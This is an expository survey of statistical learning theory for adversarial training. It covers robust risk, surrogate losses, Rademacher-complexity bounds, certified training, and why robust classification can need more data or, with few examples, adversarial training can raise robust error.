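# Robust risk in statistical learning theory: how sample size and the quality of the surrogate loss limit adversarial training

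## What is robust risk, and what separates it from the training loss?

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer. For each training example, an algorithm searches the nearby inputs for one that the current model handles badly, then adjusts the model to handle that input better. Interest in the method grew out of image recognition. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett recount in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) that Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

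Robustness on the training images carries over only partly to new ones. Yin and colleagues describe a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It withstood attack on about 96% of its training images but on 47% of the test images. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that methods from 2020 and 2021 reached roughly 80% and 60%, which still leaves a gap of 20 points.

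Statistical learning theory treats the training set as a random sample and bounds how far an average over that sample can be from the average over the whole distribution. Adversarial training adds a second source of error. Finding the worst input near each training example is hard, and the algorithm usually doesn't find it, so the loss it minimizes underestimates the worst-case loss even on the training examples. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) splits the error in the same way, into a part that depends on how well the training data cover the true distribution and a part that depends on how well the algorithm finds the worst perturbation.

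### Perturbation sets and robust error

Let D be the distribution of pairs of an input x and its correct label y, and let f be a classifier. The perturbation set B(x) contains every altered input x′ that an adversary may substitute for x. It is usually a ball, the set of all x′ within distance ε of x in a stated norm. Much of the literature uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. Xiao and colleagues set ε = 8/255 in their image experiments, so the adversary may shift every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

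Robust error is the probability, over a fresh pair (x, y) from D, that f gives a wrong label to at least one member of the perturbation set B(x). It can never be lower than ordinary error, since x belongs to B(x). A single misclassified point in B(x) counts as an error, however small a share of the set such points make up, so testing with random noise is a poor way to measure robust error.

The definition assumes that y remains the correct label everywhere in B(x), and ε must be small enough for this to hold, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). However, *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) observes that an ε-ball usually covers only part of the set of inputs that should keep the label, and gives an example of a classifier that makes no mistakes inside the balls but fails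 completely on the larger set. Every guarantee below applies only to the chosen B(x).

### From counting mistakes to a min-max problem

The number of mistakes is a poor training objective. For each example, the count jumps between 0 and 1 as the model's parameters cross some threshold and is constant everywhere else, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and can't guide training. Practitioners therefore minimise a loss ℓ(f(x), y) that varies smoothly, or nearly so. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, with f(x) a real-valued score, the margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the score has the right sign. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin). Cross-entropy, the usual choice for neural networks, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

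The worst-case loss of an example is the largest value that ℓ takes over its perturbation set:

L(f; x, y) = max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)

Robust risk, R(f), is the average of L over the distribution D. The average of L over the n training examples is the empirical robust risk, Rₙ(f). The difference R(f) − Rₙ(f) is the robust generalisation gap.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the minimisation of robust risk the central object of the field. On a finite training set the problem reads:

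minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ)

The inner maximisation corresponds to attacking a given network, and the outer minimisation to training a network to withstand the attack. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Their appeal here is that if the loss is small at every point of the perturbation set, no permitted attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

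In practice, adversarial training runs an attack on a batch of examples, replaces each example with the attack's output, and takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, shifting every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and, whenever a step leaves the permitted set B(x), projects back to the nearest point in it. Xiao and colleagues used 20 steps of size 2/255 during training.

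None of this solves the inner problem exactly. A deep network's loss has many local peaks as the input varies, and gradient steps climb whichever one is near. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will seldom do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the min-max recipe as an algorithmic approximation to robust risk. A failed attack may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search missed a better perturbation.

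### Two meanings of "surrogate loss"

The phrase "surrogate loss" stands for two different things in this literature, and papers rarely warn the reader which one they intend.

A classification surrogate, such as hinge or cross-entropy loss, replaces the count of mistakes. It is useful because it is never below that count, so it is at least 1 whenever the classifier errs and at least 0 otherwise. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) begin their analysis in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* with this inequality. Hinge loss satisfies it as it stands. Cross-entropy satisfies it with logarithms to base 2, because the true class has probability at most one half whenever the classifier errs. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) and *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) use "surrogate" in this sense.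 Both study adversarial consistency, the property that driving the surrogate's robust risk to its minimum also drives robust error to its minimum. This property can fail even for losses that are consistent in ordinary classification.

An inner surrogate replaces the maximum loss over B(x), most often with the loss at the point some attack returns. Uesato and colleagues call the average of this loss the surrogate adversarial risk. They note that it can only underestimate the robust risk, because any point the attack returns lies in B(x) and its loss cannot exceed the maximum. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns that this can give a false sense of security. The other kind of inner surrogate is a certified bound, a computable number that is provably at least as large as the maximum. Xiao and colleagues use "surrogate loss" for both kinds of inner surrogate,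 FGSM losses and certified relaxations.

A training run with cross-entropy and PGD uses both kinds of surrogate at once, and each can fail in a different way. The inner gap measures how far the attack falls short. It is the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the training attack found, averaged over examples. Uesato and colleagues define the corresponding quantity over the whole distribution and call it obscurity, because a model with a large gap still has adversarial examples that the attack doesn't find.

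### A three-coordinate example

For a linear classifier, one can do the inner maximisation by hand. If the score is f(x) = w·x with w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), an example with label +1 and a clean margin of 0.25 has a hinge loss of 0.75 before any attack. The adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.1.

The best attack moves each coordinate by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. This lowers the margin by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.1, to 0.15, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0.85. FGSM finds exactly this point because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

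A weaker attack moves only the first coordinate. The margin drops to 0.20 and the loss is 0.80, so the inner gap on this example is 0.05. Moving the second coordinate as well would bring the loss to 0.83 and the gap to 0.02. A training algorithm that uses the weaker attack cannot tell from the 0.80 alone that a loss of 0.85 was possible. The omission is obvious in three dimensions with a linear score, but not in a network with thousands of inputs and a curved loss surface.

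### Rademacher complexity and the standard bound

What remains is the error due to having only n examples. The standard tool for it is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise; *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes it as the ability to fit random labels. Toss a fair coin for each training example to get signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1. Find the function h in the class H whose values line up best with those signs, and average the result over all possible tosses:

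Rad(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

A class with a single function has complexity 0, because a fixed function's agreement with random signs averages to zero. A class has complexity ½ if, for every pattern of signs, it contains a function that equals 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 wherever it is negative.

Let H be the class of losses (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) as f ranges over the classifiers under consideration, and suppose that every loss lies between 0 and C. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, all classifiers in the class satisfy

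risk ≤ empirical risk + 2·Rad(H) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The bound has to hold for all classifiers in the class because training picks one after looking at the data. A guarantee for a single classifier fixed in advance would be useless. For the very rich class above, twice the complexity is already 1, so the bound is empty for losses between 0 and 1. It should be empty, because a good fit is no reason for trust when the class can fit any noise.

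The factor of 2 comes from comparing the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th members of the two samples changes no probabilities, so we can attach a random sign to each pair, and each sample then contributes one Rademacher complexity. The factor of 3 accounts for chance variation in the training set. Replacing one example changes the largest gap between risk and empirical risk by at most C/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of many independent variables strays from its mean, then implies that this gap exceeds its mean by at most C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), except with probability δ/2. The complexity of the actual sample can deviate from its own mean by the same amount, with the same exception probability. Because the bound counts that complexity twice, the two deviations add up to three times this amount.

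Yin and colleagues carried this over to adversarial training with almost no work. A worst-case loss is a function of (x, y) like any other, and if ℓ lies between 0 and C then so does L. The theorem therefore applies to the class of worst-case losses, H̃, as it stands:

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + 2·Rad(H̃) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Rad(H̃) is the adversarial Rademacher complexity. (Yin and colleagues multiply it by an extra factor of C, which Xiao and colleagues rightly drop. If you divide the loss by C, apply the bound for losses between 0 and 1, and multiply back, the factor cancels.) The hard part is showing that Rad(H̃) is small for a given class of networks, and for years no one could prove this for deep networks. Yin and colleagues also cite a matching lower bound, up to constants, on the largest gap for any classifier in the class, so the complexity term is not just a by-product of the proof technique.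 When it is high, some classifier in the class generalises badly, though training need not select that one.

With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and the last term is about 0.18 for n = 500 and 0.018 for n = 50,000. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the term tenfold. Requiring more confidence has a smaller effect, since cutting δ to 0.001 raises the term for n = 50,000 only to 0.026.

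Setting C = 1 requires a loss that never exceeds 1, but hinge and cross-entropy have no upper limit. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the ramp loss, which equals 1 for margins at or below 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is never below the mistake count. With γ = 1, it is the hinge loss capped at 1, so the values 0.85 and 0.80 from the example do not change.

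### The organising inequality

These pieces combine into one inequality with a separate term for each source of error. Let ℓ be a surrogate loss for classification that takes values between 0 and C and is never less than the 0-1 loss.

Start from a single pair (x, y). If some x′ in B(x) fools the classifier, the loss at that x′ is at least 1, so the maximum over B(x) is at least 1 as well. If nothing in B(x) fools it, the maximum is still at least 0. Either way the worst-case loss is at least as large as the indicator of a robust mistake, and averaging over D gives

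robust error ≤ R(f)

The adversarial Rademacher bound replaces R(f) by Rₙ(f) plus the two sampling terms. That leaves Rₙ(f), which nobody can compute for a deep network. Write x̂ᵢ for the point that the training attack returns on example i. Let Aₙ(f) be the average of ℓ(f(x̂ᵢ), yᵢ), the training loss at the attack's outputs, and let Gₙ(f) be the inner gap on the training points. By definition Rₙ(f) = Aₙ(f) + Gₙ(f). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in the class,

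robust error ≤ Aₙ(f) + Gₙ(f) + 2·Rad(H̃) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The step that introduces the attack only rearranges terms, so it holds for any attack. The attack can be weak or strong, can use gradients or not, and can depend in any way on the model and the training set.

Robey and colleagues hold that putting a surrogate inside the maximum "voids all guarantees". Their objection is sound for attacks, which depend on where the maximum occurs, but the derived bound on robust error depends only on the maximum's value and still holds. In their example, an adversary chooses between two outputs. In one, the correct class narrowly wins among K nearly equal classes; in the other, it narrowly loses a two-way contest. With K = 10, the base-2 cross-entropy is about 3.3 for the harmless output and about 1 for the mistake, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the harmless output and misses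 the adversarial example. The maximum, 3.3, is still at least 1, as the bound requires. The bound is less sharp, however, because a classifier with no robust mistakes can have a large worst-case loss.

Aₙ(f) is the only one of the four terms that the training algorithm computes. More data does not lower it and often raises it, because a model of fixed size has more examples to fit. The inner gap Gₙ(f) is an average of per-example shortfalls and has no factor of 1/√n. If PGD falls short of the true worst-case loss by the same amount on every image, the gap equals that amount whether there are five hundred images or fifty million. A better search lowers the gap, and so does a model whose loss surface is easier to search. Training minimizes only Aₙ(f), and a model can lower it by becoming harder to attack with the particular method in use, which moves error from Aₙ(f) into Gₙ(f).

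Of the two sampling terms, the confidence term shrinks as 1/√n for any model. The other, adversarial Rademacher complexity, shrinks at the same rate for the classes of weight-limited networks that have known bounds, provided the weight limits stay fixed as n grows. A better attack during training changes neither term if the class of classifiers stays the same, though it may lead training to a different classifier in that class.

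Suppose every training point looked like the three-coordinate example under the lazy attack. With 50,000 examples, the bound on robust error would be 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.018 = 0.868, plus twice the complexity. With 500 examples, the same three terms would add up to 1.03, which exceeds the largest possible error rate, so the bound would be useless even before adding the complexity. The bound is this loose, even though the classifier makes no robust mistakes on its training set, because the ramp loss with γ = 1 treats a margin of 0.15 as nearly a failure. At γ = 0.1, the ramp loss would be 0 at both the lazy attack's point and the true worst point, and the inner gap would vanish, but the complexity estimate would be ten times as large.

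One shortcut is to bound the generalisation gap of the attack's loss instead of that of the true worst-case loss. Gao and Wang did this in 2021 with the loss at FGSM's output, when no one could yet bound the complexity of true worst-case losses for deep networks. Xiao and colleagues object that such a result cannot bound the robust generalisation gap, and the inequality shows why. The result controls only the attack's loss on new data. Bounding robust error also requires adding the inner gap on new data, which no one has observed for any data point. The version above keeps the true maximum inside the complexity term, so the only inner gap it includes is the one on the n training examples.

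### Replacing the attack with a certified bound

One can remove the inner gap from the inequality altogether by training on a number that is never too low. Certified training does this. A verification method computes, for each training example, an upper bound uᵢ on the worst-case loss, and the algorithm minimises the average, Uₙ(f). Several recent papers set the two approaches side by side in these terms: *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describe adversarial training as work on a lower bound of the worst-case loss and certified training as work on an upper bound, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) distinguishes an adversarial loss from a verified loss. Since Rₙ(f) ≤ Uₙ(f), the inequality becomes

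robust error ≤ Uₙ(f) + 2·Rad(H̃) + 3C√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The inner search no longer leaves an unknown quantity, but the training loss is higher because Uₙ(f) includes looseness, the amount by which uᵢ exceeds the true worst-case loss. A loose certificate can therefore fail to show that a robust model is robust.

In the three-coordinate example, a crude certificate might replace each weight with the largest, 0.5. The margin can then fall by at most 3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 0.10, so the certified hinge loss is 0.90, compared with a true value of 0.85. A tighter certificate encloses the cube of permitted changes in a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1√3 and multiplies that radius by the Euclidean length of w. This limits the fall in the margin to about 0.107 and gives a certified loss of 0.857.

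For a given model, the attack version of the inequality is tighter than the certificate version, because Aₙ(f) + Gₙ(f) equals the empirical robust risk exactly, while Uₙ(f) exceeds it. But evaluating the attack version requires knowing the inner gap, Gₙ(f), and a certificate is one way to bound it. The worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the certificate's upper bound, so the inner gap is at most the difference between them. With the lazy attack at 0.80 and the crude certificate at 0.90, the gap is at most 0.10. With the Euclidean certificate, it is at most 0.057, close to its true value of 0.05.

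## Does robust classification need more training examples than ordinary classification?

For some data, robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification by a factor that grows with the number of input dimensions, whatever the algorithm. Proving this requires a lower bound, which means finding a distribution on which every learning algorithm fails until it has enough examples. The complexity terms in the inequality above can't establish it because they are upper bounds on the error, and a large upper bound may only mean that the proof was loose. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a lower bound for one of the simplest classification problems.

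### Two Gaussian clouds

Each class is a spherical cloud of points in d dimensions. The positive class is centred at an unknown vector θ of length √d, and the negative class at −θ. An input with label y = ±1 is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, while σ is c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. In high dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate is therefore much larger than the signal, so a classifier must combine many coordinates to predict the label reliably.

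One training example (x, y) is enough for low ordinary error. The classifier uses w = y·x as its weight vector and labels each new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. Since w equals θ plus noise, the margin on a new example averages θ·θ = d. Most of the margin's random variation comes from the dot product of two independent noise vectors, which has a standard deviation of about σ²√d = c²d. The mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays at about 1/c² as d grows. With c = 0.65, the error is about 1%.

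Suppose an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to ε. As in the three-coordinate example, the best attack on a linear score lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Nearly all of each weight in w is noise, with an average size of about 0.8σ, so the attack lowers the margin by about 0.8εσd. For fixed ε, this reduction grows as d^(5/4) and eventually exceeds the average margin of d. Averaging y·x over n examples divides the noise in the weights, and therefore the reduction, by √n. The reduction falls below d once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ², a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples of this order brings the robust error of the averaged classifier down to 1% for any ε up to 1/4. A single example still suffices when ε is below ¼·d^(−1/4).

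When d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, σ = 6.5 and ε = 1/4, training on one example gives an ordinary error of about 1% and a robust error of about 77%, which is worse than guessing. Four examples reduce the robust error to about 7%, and six reduce it to about 1%. A classifier that used θ would make almost no robust errors, so a good robust classifier exists, and the learner only lacks the data to find it.

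### Why no algorithm escapes

Schmidt and colleagues show a lower bound for every learning algorithm, which rules out the possibility that the averaging classifier is simply a poor choice. When θ is drawn at random from a standard Gaussian, any algorithm with at most a constant times ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). For large d, this bound is close to ½, the robust error of a classifier that always outputs "positive".

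The proof constructs an attack from the training data. After n examples, the learner's posterior over θ is a Gaussian whose mean z is the average of the y·x, shrunk towards zero. Given these examples, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian centred on z, and new negative inputs follow an equally wide one centred on −z. The adversary subtracts z from every positive input and adds z to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on the origin, so the inputs carry no information about their labels. Any classification rule's error rates on the two classes therefore add up to 1.

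The adversary can do this only if no coordinate of z exceeds ε. A typical coordinate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), or about √n/σ when n is small, and the largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times as big. The attack is therefore allowed when n is below about ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which is of order ε²√d / log d. This matches the upper bound up to the logarithmic factor. The attack applies the same shift to every input of a class and does not depend on the classifier, so the same perturbation works against all learning methods.

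The theorem covers every algorithm, linear or not, with any amount of computing power, but only for one family of distributions. It also averages over θ pointing in all directions, so an algorithm that uses prior knowledge of which θ are plausible can do better. Schmidt and colleagues mention the convolutional layers of image networks as an example of such knowledge. They add that real images may be less noisy than data from the model.

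### A model where rounding removes the cost

In the second model, each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where θ is now a vector of signs and τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%. Linear classifiers again need more examples to be robust, on the order of ε²d / log d for ε below 3τ. This comes to √d / log d when ε is comparable to τ. When ε is above 3τ, no linear classifier is robust, however much data it is trained on.

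A nonlinear classifier avoids this by first rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1, whichever has the same sign. An adversary with ε below 1 can't push a coordinate past zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and the classifier learned from one example has a robust error of at most 1%. Rounding doesn't help in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there already covers classifiers that round. Ordinary learning is equally easy in the two models, but robustness multiplies the number of examples needed by about √d in the Gaussian model and doesn't increase it in the other.

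Schmidt and colleagues suspected that MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, resembles the second model. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, and the network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. With these filters, ordinary training nearly matched the best robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. The same filters made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to binary.

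They also trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several training perturbation sizes and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more examples than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which was large enough for the curves to flatten, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. The tests used 20-step PGD attacks, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than the measured ones. The results agree with the theorem but don't prove that robust classification needs more examples, since a different training method might have needed fewer.

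### What the distance between the classes changes

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, kept the two Gaussian classes but allowed any covariance and any convex, symmetric perturbation set. They measured excess error, which is a classifier's robust error minus the lowest robust error any classifier could reach. The averaging classifier from the first model converges to the best ordinary classifier, which is generally not the best robust one, so its excess error can level off above zero no matter how much data it gets.

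The analysis reduces robust classification to ordinary classification. Let μ be the centre of the positive class and z the permitted shift that brings μ closest to the origin, with distance measured relative to the noise. The lowest robust error for centre μ equals the lowest ordinary error for centre μ − z. If r is the distance between the two shifted centres, the excess robust error scales as e^(−r²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order factors in r. An efficient algorithm achieves this rate, and no algorithm beats it across all problems with the same r. Ordinary classification follows the same formula with the distance between the unshifted centres, so both excess errors scale as d/n and the adversary changes the exponential factor.

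With unit noise and Euclidean perturbations of length ε, the robust rate is slower by a factor of about exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). (The paper's general version of this formula has the sign reversed.) For ‖μ‖ = 3 and ε = 1, the factor is about 12. As the dimension d grows, the factor stays constant if ε‖μ‖ is constant, grows polynomially in d if ε‖μ‖ grows like log d, and grows exponentially if ε‖μ‖ grows like d.

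The best achievable error also depends on the direction of the signal. Suppose the centre has length 6 and an adversary may shift each coordinate by 6/√d. The adversary can erase a signal spread evenly over all coordinates, leaving no classifier better than guessing, but it barely affects the best achievable error if the whole signal is in one coordinate.

These rates describe larger sample sizes than Schmidt and colleagues' bound does. They come from estimates of the mean and covariance with errors of order √(d/n), which are small only when n is well above d. The √d gap appears while n is still far below d.

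In the example with ‖μ‖ = 3, the lowest possible error also rises 17-fold, from 0.13% without an adversary to 2.3% with one. Relative to the lowest possible error, then, robust learning is no slower. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, object that lower bounds for Gaussians depend on this difference between the two optima. They eliminate the difference by studying data on which some linear classifier makes no robust errors.

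Even then, a gap remains if the classes are only just far enough apart. For every algorithm and every n, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. On the same data, the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the training points, has an ordinary error of order 1/n. Only one of the many boundaries that separate the classes is far enough from both to withstand the adversary. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with d.

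The task gets easier if the classes stay separated by a margin γ even after the adversary perturbs the inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a perceptron, which corrects its weights whenever it misclassifies an example, on worst-case inputs. Its robust error is of order (Δ/γ)²/n, where Δ is the Euclidean diameter of the data, including the perturbation sets. This rate can depend on the dimension d through Δ, although they describe it as independent of dimension. If an attack can change each coordinate by up to r, the perturbation set is a cube with diameter 2r√d, so the rate depends on d unless r shrinks or γ grows as d increases.

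Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, show that for a class of given VC dimension, the right algorithm can learn robustly with no more examples than ordinary learning needs on its worst distribution, up to constants. For linear classifiers, that worst case already takes on the order of d examples, well above √d. These results are compatible with those of Schmidt and colleagues, who compare the two tasks on one distribution where ordinary learning is easy. Hanneke and Shaeiri still cite them for the extra examples robust learning needs there.

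Requiring robustness to every perturbation can account for part of the increase in the number of training examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a class of classifiers for which this number falls to the ordinary level if the classifier may fail on a small fraction of each perturbation set. The result proves only that such a class exists, and the relaxed requirement doesn't protect against an adversary who finds the perturbations on which the classifier fails.

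### The extra examples need no labels

In the Gaussian model, the learner lacks precise information about the coordinates of θ, which unlabelled inputs also contain. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem and develops a training method based on this fact. TheLaTeX-free statement of the theorem scales the model so that n₀ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. With labelled data alone, 4ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀ examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. With only n₀ labelled examples, adding 288ε²√(d/n₀)·n₀ unlabelled inputs is enough for the same robust error. By these bounds, the learner needs 72 times as many inputs when they are unlabelled, but no more labels than ordinary learning requires.

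The method is self-training, in which a classifier trained on the labelled examples guesses labels for the rest. A second classifier then averages the inputs, weighted by those guesses. Each right guess contributes θ to the average and each wrong one contributes −θ, so as long as right guesses outnumber wrong ones, the mistakes shorten the estimate of θ but don't change its direction. The noise averages out. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and therefore 1/α² times as many inputs in total, which is four times as many when half are irrelevant.

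Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and used an ordinarily trained network to predict the missing labels. They then trained a second network with TRADES, which adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for how much the predictions change under the worst perturbation found. Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the labelled images alone, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training on the same images without the robust loss reached 96.4% ordinary accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the extra data improved robustness only when combined with the robust loss.

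The unlabelled images suited the task unusually well because they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken, and a classifier had picked out the relevant ones. SVHN gives a cleaner comparison because its 531,000 extra images have true labels that researchers can hide. With the labels hidden, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the labels added at most one more point.

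Two other groups reached similar conclusions at the same time. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust risk into an accuracy part, which requires labels, and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under perturbation and does not require labels. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), adding unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 gave over 95% of the improvement gained from adding the same number of labelled images. Later record-setting methods on CIFAR-10 used generated images instead of collected ones as their extra data.

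### When more data, or adversarial training itself, makes things worse

More training data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, but that accuracy can fall even while robustness improves. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Chen and colleagues proved that additional data can widen the gap in this accuracy between adversarially trained and ordinary models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that more data can raise an adversarially trained model's accuracy on these inputs, lower it, or do each in turn.

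More training data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary learners on unaltered inputs, as a one-dimensional Gaussian example shows. Let the class centres be at +0.8 and −0.8, with unit noise, and let the adversary shift inputs by up to 1. The robust learner chooses a weight w between −1 and 1 to minimise a linear loss, the average of −y·w·x at the worst shifted input. The best choice is w = 0 if the average of y·x lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise w = ±1 with the sign of that average. With one training example, noise carries the average above 1 in 42% of cases, and the learner chooses w = 1, which is best for unaltered inputs. This happens in 16% of cases with 25 examples and 2% with 100. An ordinary learner gets the sign right 79% of the time with one example and almost always with 25. The robust learner still improves at its own task with more data, because an adversary who can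 shift inputs by 1 can reverse a signal of 0.8, which makes w = 0 the right choice. The result depends on the linear loss, the limit on w and a perturbation larger than the signal.

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, report that in their setting, adversarial training on few examples raises robust error itself. Their theorem assumes that there are fewer examples than dimensions. The first coordinate equals r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are Gaussian noise. The adversary either changes only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, or makes changes to any coordinates whose absolute sizes sum to less than r/2. Training finds the maximum-margin linear classifier on the attacked examples, the classifier that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to. Under these conditions, robust error rises steadily with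 the size of the perturbation used in training.

With few examples in many dimensions, a classifier can separate the training set using the noise coordinates alone. The maximum-margin solution combines signal and noise in proportion to the margin each provides. Adversarial training shrinks the margin from the signal but not the margin from the noise, so the solution relies more on noise, which doesn't help classify new data. For d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 12, unit noise and a test attack of size 4.5, the robust error is about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after training against the same attack. The inner maximisation is exact here and both classifiers fit the training set perfectly, so the increase in error comes entirely from having too few examples.

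The result depends on the attack targeting the signal. If the adversary could shift every coordinate, adversarial training would also penalize weight on the noise coordinates. Clarysse and colleagues therefore looked for the effect using visible alterations that hide part of the object, such as masks, darkening and motion blur, and found it on several image datasets. With black 2×2 masks on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data but lower robust error on large ones.

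## Is it enough to pick the model with the lowest robust training error?

Picking the model with the lowest robust training error isn't always enough. It can fail at every sample size, even for a very simple class of classifiers with VC dimension 1. The VC dimension V is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, picking the classifier with the fewest training mistakes works for any class with finite V. If some classifier in the class never errs, this rule's error after n examples is of order V/n, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the data distribution. If none is perfect, the rule's error is within order √(V/n) of the best classifier's.

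The theorems below use the number of robust mistakes rather than a surrogate loss. They assume that the learner can compute the exact worst case over B(x) and find the classifier in the class with the fewest robust training mistakes. We call this procedure robust minimisation. Adversarial training only approximates it, but the failures below occur even when it is carried out exactly, so weak attacks and poor optimisation do not cause them.

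### A class with VC dimension 1 and unlimited robust complexity

The ordinary rule works because, when V is finite and n is large, training error is close to true error for every classifier in the class at once. For robust minimisation, the same argument requires robust training error to be close to true robust error for every classifier. Each classifier therefore defines a function that equals 1 on (x, y) if the classifier mislabels some point in B(x), and 0 otherwise. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call the VC dimension of this class of functions the adversarial VC dimension. They prove that robust minimisation works whenever this dimension is finite.

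Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) show in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that the adversarial VC dimension can be infinite when V is 1. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both have the correct label +1, and their perturbation sets, B(x₁) and B(x₂), don't overlap. Consider four classifiers. The first answers +1 everywhere. The second answers −1 only at one point in B(x₁), and the third only at one point in B(x₂). The fourth answers −1 only at one point in each set, and these points differ from the ones used by the second and third. In order, the four classifiers make robust mistakes on neither input, on x₁ alone, on x₂ alone and on both. These are all the possible patterns, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2.

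The ordinary VC dimension is still 1, because at most one classifier outputs −1 at any given point. To label two points in every possible way, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 at both points and another that outputs −1 only at the first. Two classifiers would then output −1 at the first point.

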